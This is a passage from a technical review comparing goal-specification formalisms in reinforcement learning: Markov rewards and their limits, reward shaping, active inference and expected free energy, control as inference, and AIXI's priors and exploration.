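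No weighted sum of the two totals gives this result. With weights w₁ and w₂, driving back and forth is worth 4(w₁ + w₂), which is better than staying parked only if w₁ + w₂ is positive. But then the two policies that stay in one village are worth more on average, 5(w₁ + w₂), so at least one of them is better than driving back and forth.

This rules out every Markov reward, because Skalse and Abate prove that if any such reward reproduces the ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Their theorem also shows that, apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can express strict priorities between rewards, the goal of maximising one reward while limiting another, or the goal of maximising how many rewards reach a threshold. They compare the result to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

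Risk aversion is hard to express as a Markov reward for a similar reason. Economists often model it with a utility that grows more slowly as wealth increases, such as the square root. A gain of 5 then adds 2.24 to the utility of someone who has nothing, but only 1 to that of someone who already has 4. A Markov reward must be the same in both cases if the states and actions are the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, the total return under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return under the other. Therefore, no Markov reward can turn a return into its square root, its logarithm or an exponential utility.

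Other goals concern what the agent could do. For example, a cleaning robot may have to remain able to return to its charger, whether or not it goes there. In one house it can climb back up a ramp, and in another the ramp is too steep. A reward that penalises being at the bottom of the ramp suits the second house but not the first. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. They prove that a Markov reward can express a modal goal in any one environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. Writing a separate reward for each house also requires knowing which ramps the robot can climb, which a learner is supposed to discover for itself.

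Non-modal goals can have this problem too. Abel and colleagues show that even when a task can be expressed as a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

### How the languages of goals compare

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying a goal. One formalism contains another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may be random but depend only on the current state. The table lists six of the 17, each with a ranking it can't produce.

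| Formalism | How it scores a policy | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted reward | The same side at both junctions |
| Reward machine | The same, but a finite automaton that reads the history selects the reward function | "Open the door eventually" |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula about the whole trajectory is true | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
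| Limit average reward | Long-run average reward per step | A preference about the first few steps only |
| Function of trajectories | Expected value of any number assigned to each whole trajectory | "At least a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more" |
| Function of trajectory distributions | Any number assigned to the distribution over trajectories | Some strict priorities among several rewards |

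Markov rewards, reward machines, functions of trajectories and functions of trajectory distributions form a chain in which each can express everything the one before it can, and more. Temporal logic and limit average reward lie inside functions of trajectories, but neither contains the other, and neither contains or is contained in Markov rewards or reward machines. Functions of trajectory distributions also cover goals about how often the agent visits each state, which matter for active inference. Arbitrary rankings of policies are at the top of the order because they can express everything by definition.

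The door example shows why reward machines can't express every temporal logic goal. Suppose a robot opens a door with probability ε at each step, and the goal is to open it eventually. For any positive ε, the robot is certain to succeed, so its policy scores 1 under temporal logic. If ε is 0, the policy scores 0. Discounted reward changes continuously with ε, so no reward machine can assign the same score to every positive ε and a lower score to zero.

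These results assume policies without memory, and some of the inclusions fail if policies can use the history. Subramani and colleagues didn't examine how hard each formalism is to optimise, though they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable.

They raise an objection to moving far up the order. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, a function of trajectories can express any ranking of trajectory distributions that satisfies independence and continuity. Someone who accepts those axioms therefore has little reason to use anything more expressive.

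The clinic van example is an argument against independence. By the health service's standard, staying in the east and staying in the west both score 0, so they are equally good. Independence requires that choosing between them by coin toss be no better than either. But the coin toss gives each village 5 expected patients, and a fair-minded planner could reasonably prefer it. So whether reward is expressive enough depends partly on whether one accepts this preference.

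### What memory repairs, and what it costs

State augmentation solves the traffic problem by splitting the second junction into two states, one for a robot that chose "left" at the first junction and one for a robot that chose "right". A reward of 1 for repeating the earlier choice then gives the acceptable policies a value of γ and the others 0. A reward machine gives the same values but stores the earlier choice in the reward function. The robot can then follow an acceptable policy without memory, but if it can't see the machine's state, it may receive 1 or 0 for the same action at the second junction.

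If the state holds the whole history h, we can express any utility over histories. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for transition t as the change in utility it causes,

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel. If utility is the square root of the total gain, a gain of 4 followed by a gain of 5 gives rewards of 2 and 1, which add up to √9 = 3. If the agent discounts its rewards, dividing the reward at step n by γⁿ cancels the discount.

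Often much less memory is enough. Square-root utility, for example, requires only the total gained so far. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds such a running total, or stock, to the state. This allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

Memory doesn't repair violations of independence. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It maximises the mean of its total reward minus λ times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. The second plan is better when λ is greater than 2, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it.

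Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state. That lets the agent follow the best plan, but the variance penalty also violates independence. With λ = 3, a guaranteed 2 is better than a guaranteed 1, but a coin toss between 2 and 0 scores −2, which is worse than the −0.25 for a coin toss between 1 and 0. No reward based on histories can reproduce this ranking.

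Remembering the past doesn't help with modal goals either. If the cleaning robot goes down the ramp and stays there, its history can be identical in both houses, even though it meets its goal in only one.

Where memory does work, it slows learning. With ten junctions instead of two, the traffic problem has 10 states without memory, 19 if the agent remembers its first choice, and 1,023 if it remembers every choice. In the last case, an agent that learns about each state separately has to relearn what to do at the tenth junction for each of 512 possible pasts. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

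Augmentation can also tie a reward to one environment. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one route, a Markov reward can replace returns with their square roots or any other function of them. This works because each state determines what the agent has gained on the way to it. But the designer has to calculate each reward from the gains along that route, so the rewards become wrong if those gains change. A formula that computes utility from the recorded history avoids this problem but requires storing the history or a summary of it.

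A goal written as a reward can still be hard to combine with other goals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that can collect a large cheese and one of two small ones, which lie on opposite sides of its path. If the rat averages its two best routes, it goes straight to the large cheese and misses both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals before planning a new route.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress in hierarchical planning. Its evidence is that nobody has found a way to split the value function into parts for a problem as large as the video game Zelda, where rewards are rare. This shows a gap in current methods, but it doesn't show that reward maximisation makes such a split impossible.

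### Changing the reward without changing the goal

Different rewards can also express the same goal, as the thermostat's reward did before and after rescaling. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious change, known as potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the discounted sum of these additions is

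(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each later potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With finitely many states and γ below 1, nothing is left over in the limit. Every policy's value from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the five-cell corridor from the discussion of homomorphisms, the agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal in the middle. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and let γ = 0.9. A move from a far cell to a near one now gives 1.1, and a move back gives −0.8. Starting in a far cell, going straight to the goal is worth 2.9 instead of 0.9. Moving back and forth forever is worth 2 instead of 0, so it is still worth 0.9 less than going straight to the goal.

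A careless bonus can change the best policy. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away. From a far cell, going to the goal is then worth 2.8, but moving back and forth is worth 5.26. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting the reward.

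Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only addition to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

Shaping keeps the ranking of policies over an infinite horizon, but it changes preferences between short histories, which Bowling and colleagues count as part of a goal. In the original corridor, moving from the far cell to the near one and bumping into the wall are equally good after one step, because both give a reward of 0. With shaping, the move gives 1.1 and the bump gives 0.2.

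This early feedback also changes learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include the potential. In the corridor, the equivalent unshaped learner starts with estimates of −2 for the far cells, −1 for the near ones and 0 for the goal. Shaping thus gives the learner a first guess about which states are better, and a misleading guess can slow learning even though the optimal policy stays the same.

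According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies that reported faster learning with potential-based shaping used grid worlds or other small systems. Most successful applications in robotics have instead added simpler bonuses directly to the reward, without any guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

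## Is reward maximisation a special case of active inference, or the reverse?

One can treat reward maximisation as the special case of active inference in which an agent prefers only the most rewarding states, or treat active inference as reward maximisation with an unusual reward. Each translation works under certain conditions, which concern whether the agent plans a fixed sequence of actions or a policy, and what its reward may depend on.

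### Expected free energy

Let Q(s | a) be the agent's prediction of future states if it carries out the action sequence a, and let C(s) be its preferred distribution over those states. The expected free energy of a is

G(a) = KL(Q(s | a) ‖ C(s)) + E[H(P(o | s))].

In active inference, the divergence is called the risk. The other term, the ambiguity, is the entropy of the observations each state would produce, averaged over the predicted states. Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. In an MDP the agent sees the state itself, so the ambiguity is zero.

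To translate a reward R into preferences, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, add a factor β to the softmax recipe, so that C(s) is proportional to exp(βR(s)). The number β > 0 measures how strongly the agent prefers states with more reward. In an MDP, substituting this into the definition gives

G(a) = −β E[R] − H(Q) + constant,

where E[R] is the expected total reward and H(Q) is the entropy of the predicted path of states. Minimising G therefore means maximising E[R] + H(Q)/β. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable futures, and the bonus shrinks as β grows.

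This explains why the preference-matching thermostat did not choose "hold" when the temperature was comfortable. Switching the heater off has an expected reward 0.2 lower than "hold", but its outcome has 0.50 nats more entropy. The thermostat therefore chooses "off" as long as β is below 0.50/0.2 = 2.5, and its preferences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 correspond to a β of 2.08. If the designer raised the preferred probability of a comfortable room above 0.86, the thermostat would choose "hold", as the reward maximiser does.

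### When the translation gives optimal actions

A policy is Bellman optimal if it earns the highest expected total reward from every state at every time. Da Costa and colleagues examine whether active inference agents choose such actions, beginning with the standard procedure:

1. Predict the path of states for every action sequence up to the horizon.
2. Compute G for each sequence and give the sequence a weight of exp(−G).
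3. For each possible first action, add up the weights of the sequences that begin with it.
4. Take the action with the largest total, then plan again from the next state.

They prove that, as β grows without limit, this procedure is Bellman optimal for a horizon of one step, but not for longer horizons.

A two-step problem shows what goes wrong when an agent plans a fixed sequence of actions. Action A leads to state x or state y with equal probability. Pressing "left" at x or "right" at y earns 1, and pressing the wrong button earns 0. Action B leads to a state where either button earns 0.7. Only the button presses earn reward. A Bellman-optimal agent chooses A because it will see which state it has reached and press the correct button. A fixed sequence such as "A, left" succeeds only half the time.

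| | A, then a fixed button | B, then a fixed button |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Entropy of the path | 0.69 | 0 |
| G, without the constant | −0.5β − 0.69 | −0.7β |

The standard procedure therefore picks B once β exceeds ln 2/0.2, or about 3.5. Adding up the weights of the sequences that share a first action doesn't change this threshold, since each first action begins two sequences with the same G. A common shortcut that treats each time step separately counts the entropy of x and y twice, which raises the threshold to 6.9.

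When β is below the threshold, the agent chooses A for its entropy, then plans again at x or y and presses the correct button, for a reward of 1. Raising β was supposed to make the agent a better reward maximiser, but raising it above the threshold reduces the reward to 0.7.

A low β isn't a solution, though. Suppose we change the problem so that x leads to 1 and y leads to 0, whichever button the agent presses. Now A is worth only 0.5, but every sequence has the same G as before. The standard procedure therefore treats the two problems identically when it chooses its first action, so no value of β gives the right choice in both.

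The remedy is to plan a policy. Karl Friston and colleagues proposed a recursive scheme in 2021, which they call sophisticated inference. It defines the expected free energy of a single action as

G(a | s) = KL(P(· | s, a) ‖ C) + E[min G(a′ | s′)],

where the minimum runs over the next action a′ and the expectation over the next state s′. In the original problem, A now has a G of −β − 0.69 and B still has −0.7β, so the agent picks A at every β. In the altered problem, it picks B once β exceeds 3.5. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, this scheme is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon. It then coincides with backward induction, which finds the best last action for every state and works back from there.

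If nothing in the problem is random, the agent knows in advance which state it will reach, so a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as a policy. The standard procedure then also finds optimal actions at longer horizons if β is large enough.

How large β must be depends on the problem. If the best action earns only 0.01 more reward than its rival, and the rival has one more bit of entropy, β must exceed 69. But setting β to infinity from the start doesn't work, because the preferred distribution would then give zero probability to every state except the most rewarding ones. In the two-step problem, every sequence passes through a state with no reward, so every G would be infinite. The theorems instead take the limit, as β grows, of the actions the agent chooses at finite β.

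They also assume a finite number of states, actions and time steps, no discounting, and an agent that already knows the transition probabilities and the reward function. The reward depends only on the state, but including the previous state and action in the state covers rewards that also depend on them. In a POMDP, the agent must also infer its beliefs exactly. Da Costa and colleagues concede that the published version of sophisticated inference generally doesn't do this, so how much reward it collects in practice depends on how accurate its approximations are.

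Within these limits the translation preserves optimality, but it doesn't meet the standard of "same optimal policies", because an action that maximises reward may not be optimal for the active inference agent. When several actions earn the most reward, the agent chooses among them by the entropy of their future states, and in a POMDP also by their ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open.

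### Turning preferences back into a reward

For the reverse translation, suppose an agent prefers two states equally, so C is (½, ½). It has three buttons. The first always leads to the first state, the second always leads to the second, and the third leads to either with equal probability. The divergences of their outcome distributions from C are ln 2, ln 2 and 0, so the agent presses the third button. No reward on states can make that button strictly best. If the two states have rewards r₁ and r₂, the third button's expected reward is (r₁ + r₂)/2, which can't exceed both r₁ and r₂.

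A reward that depends on the action can reproduce the choice. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the general formula for MDPs,

R(s, a) = −KL(P(· | s, a) ‖ C).

With this reward, the recursion for sophisticated inference becomes the undiscounted Bellman equation, so in any single MDP, sophisticated inference is reward maximisation. But the reward contains the transition probabilities, so the designer must recalculate it whenever the environment changes.

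As with modal goals, no single reward would work for the three buttons if an engineer could rewire them in any order. When button 1 gives the even odds, its average reward must be higher than button 2's reward in either state, and therefore higher than button 2's average. When button 2 gives the even odds, its average must be higher than button 1's, which contradicts the first requirement.

Tossing a coin between the two certain buttons leads to each state half the time, as the third button does. An objective that scored whole policies by their distribution over states would rate the coin toss and the third button equally. It would also violate the independence axiom, as the health service's goal for the clinic van did. Expected free energy instead scores each action before averaging, so the coin toss has an expected divergence of ln 2.

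In a POMDP, the reward has to depend on the agent's belief as well. Araya-López and colleagues introduced such rewards in 2010 for tasks where the aim is to reduce uncertainty, such as exploring an area. A belief is a function of the history, so a belief-based reward is also a history-based reward.

However, allowing rewards on beliefs is a substantial concession. In an ordinary belief MDP, the reward is the true expected reward if the agent's model is correct, but a reward for certainty can't be interpreted this way. In the tiger problem, an agent that thinks its hearing is 85% accurate expects to gain 0.27 nats of information from the first sound. If its hearing is actually 65% accurate, the sound carries only 0.05 nats, but the agent would still collect the larger reward for becoming confident.

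The agent's behaviour also depends on the exact form of the reward. A reward for low entropy in the next belief is highest for an agent that is already certain. Expected free energy instead rewards information gain, the expected change in belief, which is zero for such an agent. Wei shows that the resulting reward is a concave function of the belief. The usual reward is linear in the belief and gives a convex value function, under which more certain beliefs generally have higher value. The concave reward doesn't guarantee this, so the agent may pursue information at the expense of its task.

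### Does a reward maximiser need a bonus for information?

If preferences concern observations instead of states, and beliefs are exact, we can rewrite expected free energy as

−G = E[ln C(o)] + information gain.

Advocates of active inference often count the information gain as an advantage over reinforcement learning. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, illustrate this claimed advantage with a T-shaped maze. One upper arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A cue in the bottom arm shows which arm pays. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. Their active inference agent visits the cue and then collects $1,000, while their reward maximiser chooses its first move at random because every location has an expected reward of zero.

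This reward maximiser looks only one step ahead. If it planned both moves, it would value visiting the cue at $1,000. Going straight to an upper arm is also worth $1,000 on average, because the agent learns the answer there and earns either $2,000 or nothing in total. Staying in the middle is worth nothing. So a reward maximiser seeks information when it leads to reward, without needing a separate bonus.

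*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* attributes the choice of the cue over an upper arm to risk aversion. But the formula for G doesn't produce risk aversion if log preferences are proportional to money. On the first move, an upper arm and the bottom arm have the same expected reward and the same entropy, since the agent doesn't know which arm pays in either case. Even with recursive planning, the two moves tie. In the two-step problem with x and y, the agent at low β actually preferred a coin toss between 1 and 0 to a certain 0.7, even when it couldn't influence the result. The agent avoids the gamble only if its preferences give the loss more weight than the gain. The paper notes that a reward maximiser also avoids the gamble if the loss is changed to $1,001.

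Wei offers a better explanation of the information-gain bonus. A standard active inference agent plans a fixed sequence of actions, as if it couldn't revise the plan after future observations. This leaves out the benefit of acting on what it learns, and the bonus partly makes up for that.

The information bonus doesn't grow with the reward at stake, however. Suppose the middle of the maze pays $1 per step, and each dollar adds 1 to the log preference. Staying there for both moves scores 2. The best sequence that begins with the cue scores 1.69, from 0.69 nats of information and $1 for returning to the middle. The standard agent therefore stays and earns $2, although following the cue would earn $1,000. An agent using sophisticated inference visits an informative location first, because its plan includes the later $1,000.

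Wei's main theorem compares two agents that plan fixed sequences, one with the bonus and one without. Let I be the average information gain per step under the best policy, R_max the largest absolute reward, and K a limit on how much more often either agent reaches any belief and action than the best policy does. Apart from a shared term, the agent without the bonus loses at most

(K + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)²

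compared with the best policy. The bonus lowers this bound by (K + 1) I/(1 − γ).

This is limited evidence that the bonus helps, because a lower upper bound doesn't imply a smaller loss. The bounds are also very loose. If γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −3 and 0, the information gain is 2 and K is 1 (its most favourable value), the bounds are 1,080 and 1,040, although no policy can lose more than 30.

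The theorem also requires every action to yield at least 2 nats of information. An observation can't carry more information about the hidden state than that state's entropy, so the problem must have at least eight hidden states. This rules out the tiger problem and the maze, where there are at most 0.69 nats to learn. It also rules out long problems in which the hidden state never changes, since the agent would soon run out of things to learn. Wei replies that the agents differ very little when uncertainty disappears within a few steps. The maze with the $1 payment is a counterexample, because a single observation there is worth almost $1,000.

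Wei reaches a different conclusion for sophisticated inference, which already includes the benefit of future observations. The information gain is therefore an addition to the optimal objective, equivalent to a reward of 1/β per nat. This reward is negligible when β is large, but when β is small the agent may keep gathering information after it has learned enough to act.

### Control as inference

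Reinforcement learning has its own way of treating choice as probabilistic inference, called control as inference, which Sergey Levine described in a 2018 tutorial. It adds a variable to the model that records whether each step was "optimal". The probability that a step was optimal is set to exp(r(s, a)), where r is the reward, shifted so that it is never positive. The agent then assumes every step was optimal and infers which actions it probably took.

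Taken literally, assuming success makes the agent seek risk. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 0 or −3 with equal probability, for an average of −1.5, and a safe action gives −0.9. The safe action is better on average, but the gamble's probability of being "optimal" is (1 + e⁻³)/2 = 0.52, while the safe action's is e^(−0.9) = 0.41. An agent that assumes success therefore infers that it probably gambled and was lucky. Researchers prevent this by fixing the transition probabilities, so that the agent can revise only its beliefs about its actions. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the agent then maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions.

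*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference between the two approaches to how they encode value. Control as inference encodes it in a likelihood, the probability of optimality given a state and action, while active inference encodes it in the prior, by making preferred observations more probable in the agent's model. If an active inference agent instead encodes its preferences in the likelihood of observations given states, its objective in a POMDP becomes the same as the control as inference objective in an MDP.

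The choice affects how the agents explore. Millidge and colleagues extend control as inference to POMDPs and find that it penalises ambiguous observations but has no term for information gain. Information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus their ambiguity. Both approaches therefore penalise ambiguity, but active inference adds a bonus for varied observations. This bonus also makes active inference match a distribution instead of maximising a reward. In control as inference, the only entropy bonus is for actions, so agents explore at random instead of seeking informative states.

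Keeping value in a separate variable lets the rest of the model remain an accurate description of the world. Active inference uses the same observations to describe both what the agent expects and what it wants. Millidge and colleagues see this as a loss of one degree of freedom, though they note that it fits theories of the mind that don't separate perception from action.

### Is expected free energy the only candidate?

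Variational free energy measures how well an agent's beliefs and model explain its current observations. The usual argument for expected free energy is that an agent that always minimises variational free energy must expect to minimise it in the future too. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this doesn't lead to expected free energy. They derive a different quantity, the free energy of the future, which they consider the more natural extension. Expected free energy is this quantity minus the information gain, so on their account the drive to explore is built into its definition.

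"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" concludes that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible, because one way of writing that quantity contains a penalty for information gain. But this depends on how the preferences are specified. If they are a distribution C(o) over observations alone, and the agent's beliefs are exact, the other term contains the same information gain with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. This leaves −E[ln C(o)], so the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser with ln C(o) as its reward.

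As an alternative, they propose the free energy of the expected future, the divergence between the futures the agent predicts and the futures it prefers. Under the same assumptions, the three objectives differ by one term at a time:

- Free energy of the future: −E[ln C(o)].
- Free energy of the expected future: −E[ln C(o)] − H(o), where H(o) is the entropy of the predicted observations.
- Expected free energy: −E[ln C(o)] − H(o) + ambiguity.

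Suppose a hidden coin shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an agent that prefers both readings equally must choose an instrument. A clear instrument shows the coin's value, a broken one shows a random digit, and a stuck one always shows 0. The table gives the value of each objective, which the agent minimises.

| Instrument | Free energy of the future | Free energy of the expected future | Expected free energy |
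|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stuck | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only expected free energy ranks the clear instrument above the broken one. Millidge and colleagues expect their alternative to lead to the same exploration as expected free energy, because both contain the same information gain. But their alternative also gives a higher score to unpredictable readings, which in this case exactly offsets the information lost with the broken instrument.

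*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) holds that the imperative stays the same however one rearranges the terms or changes the assumptions. This is true of rearranging the terms, which can't change the total, but replacing the objective with one of its rivals does change what the agent chooses, as the table shows.

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) offers a defence from physics. It derives expected free energy as an upper bound on how surprising a system's future internal and active states are, so minimising expected free energy also limits that surprise. For future observations, though, Millidge and colleagues find that with accurate beliefs, expected free energy is a lower bound on the quantity the agent is supposed to keep small. The two results don't contradict each other because they concern different quantities. The physical result applies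 to systems that have settled into a statistical steady state, and a designer choosing an objective for a new machine has no such steady state to start from.

### Can active inference reproduce every agent?

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* makes a much broader claim than the Bellman theorems. It claims that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the paper's assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences. The agent and its environment must form a random process with countably many possible paths. The agent must also be "precise", meaning the complete path of the external world determines everything the agent observes and does.

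The derivation is short. Let s be a path of the external world and P(s) its probability given the history so far. Since s determines the agent's actions a, learning a only rules out the paths on which the agent acts differently. For the paths that remain, P(s | a) = P(s)/P(a). Therefore

KL(P(s | a) ‖ P(s)) = ln(1/P(a)) = −ln P(a).

If we call P(s | a) the agent's predictions and P(s) its preferences, the divergence on the left is the risk. The ambiguity is zero, because s also determines the observations. So expected free energy equals −ln P(a), and the most probable actions have the lowest expected free energy.

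This holds for any agent that meets the assumptions, but only because the "preferences" are the actual probabilities of what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own behaviour. If a robot turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, the expected free energies of turning left and right are 0.11 and 2.30. If we reprogram it to do the opposite, the two values swap because the preferences change with the program. A robot that always drives into walls would count as preferring collisions. Skalse and Abate's remark that any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward has a similar weakness, since we can't learn from either result what the agent was built to achieve.

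The precision assumption is also demanding. A learning algorithm that explores with its own random number generator satisfies it only if the generator's state counts as part of the external world. Wei considers it an open question whether real environments satisfy the assumption. The ambiguity is always zero in the derivation, so the derivation doesn't support the claim that agents seek out unambiguous observations. The ambiguity becomes positive only when a modeller replaces the full external path with a coarser description, such as a POMDP, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

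The translation therefore preserves behaviour but not an independent goal. When an engineer swaps "on" and "off", the lookup-table thermostat leaves a cold room cold. The derivation can describe the thermostat before and after the swap, but only by assigning it a new preference for cold rooms afterwards. A designer who writes down the preferences in advance can predict how an active inference agent will respond to the new wiring, but the universality result doesn't guarantee that the thermostat will respond the same way.

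## What does universal AI contain, and what can contain it?

The universality result for active inference covers nearly every agent, but only because it changes the preferences to fit each agent's behaviour. Universal AI instead keeps a single objective, expected reward, and allows almost any environment. Its best-known agent, AIXI, is therefore an obvious candidate for a formalism that contains the others.

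### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept x = (o, r), where o is an observation and r is a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability ν(x | h, a) of each percept x after history h and action a. AIXI's class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true values. Some programs stop producing percepts, so the probabilities may add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, suggest reading the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies.

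AIXI gives each environment an initial weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. This length depends on the choice of a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. After history h, Bayes' rule turns the initial weights into w(ν | h), and AIXI predicts the next percept with the mixture

ξ(x | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(x | h, a).

It then plans as if ξ were the true environment. The value of an action is

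Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(x | h, a) [r + γ max Q(hax, a′)],

where the sum runs over percepts and the maximum over the next action a′. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. This alternation of averages and maxima is called expectimax.

Suppose only two environments were possible. In the first, which has a three-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the second, which has a five-bit program, the rewards are swapped. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI is 80% sure that the left button gives the reward. If it has two presses and doesn't discount, starting with the left button has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, because AIXI switches buttons if the first press gives 0. Starting with the right button has an expected total reward of 1.2.

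### What lies inside the class

Every finite MDP or POMDP with computable probabilities is in AIXI's class of environments, once we rescale the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and add it to the percept. For the tiger problem, a program computes each percept's probability by updating a belief about which door the tiger is behind. The class also contains Jaeger's probability clock, which has no exact model with finitely many hidden states.

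If the true environment ν is in the class, the mixture gives every history at least 2^(−K(ν)) times the probability that ν gives it. So if ν has a 100-bit program, AIXI's predictions lose at most 100 bits in total compared with those of someone who knew ν, however long the history. But Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimates become accurate only for its own policy, so it may stay wrong about actions it never takes.

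AIXI's class contains the problems of reinforcement learning, but AIXI does not inherit the guarantees of the algorithms that solve them. Q-learning finds the optimal policy of a finite MDP if it keeps trying every action in every state. AIXI tries an action only if it expects the trial to be worthwhile. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5, and the right button either always gives 1 or always gives 0. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent tries the right button only if it assigns a probability above 1/11 (about 9%) to the button giving 1. An agent that starts at 5% never tries it, even if the button does give 1. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 1%, and the same agent would try it.

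A Bayesian agent's performance is guaranteed to approach the optimum if its mixture covers only ergodic MDPs and its effective horizon grows without limit. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. AIXI's mixture also covers environments with traps, and Leike and Hutter show that the guarantee can then fail even if the true environment is harmless, such as a pair of buttons.

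### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine matters little. If the sequence is deterministic and computable, switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. Their "dogmatic prior" can make it follow almost any computable policy.

Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, the right button gives 1, and π always presses left. Let values be discounted averages per step, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and set ε = 0.05.

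1. Define an environment ν that behaves just like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Since π is computable, ν is in AIXI's class.
2. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so this is still a universal mixture, and some universal machine produces it.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no percept can shift weight from one to the other. Their shares stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or 95.2% and 4.8%.
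4. Pressing right is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most 0.048 under ξ′. Pressing left is worth more than this whenever ξ values π above 0.05.

If ξ's estimate for the left button never falls to 0.05, AIXI presses left forever and earns a tenth of what it could. Its predictions about the left button become accurate, but they give it no information about the right one.

Requiring universal machines to be able to simulate each other with short programs wouldn't easily exclude this prior. According to Leike and Hutter, programs for the original machine need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits on the new one, which is five bits here. Programs for the new machine need roughly as many extra bits on the original as it takes to describe the original machine, π and ε.

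The same construction can make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. This doesn't happen if AIXI cares only about the next reward, since no later punishment can then deter it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the construction to classes that do not contain their own mixture.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes that policy's choice at a certain point, and 0 forever otherwise.

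One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples an environment from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then samples again. This makes the agent asymptotically optimal on average, but such exploration can be dangerous. An agent may meet some criteria of asymptotic optimality by entering a trap, because even the best policy earns very little from there.

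### AIXI as a reinforcement learning problem

In the reverse direction, AIXI's problem becomes an MDP over complete histories, as any environment does. The probability of moving from h to the longer history hax is ξ(x | h, a), and an absorbing state with a reward of 0 receives any missing probability. AIXI's policy is an optimal policy of this MDP. The MDP is already known, so there is nothing to learn about it. The history includes what AIXI learns about its environment, just as a belief state includes a POMDP agent's information.

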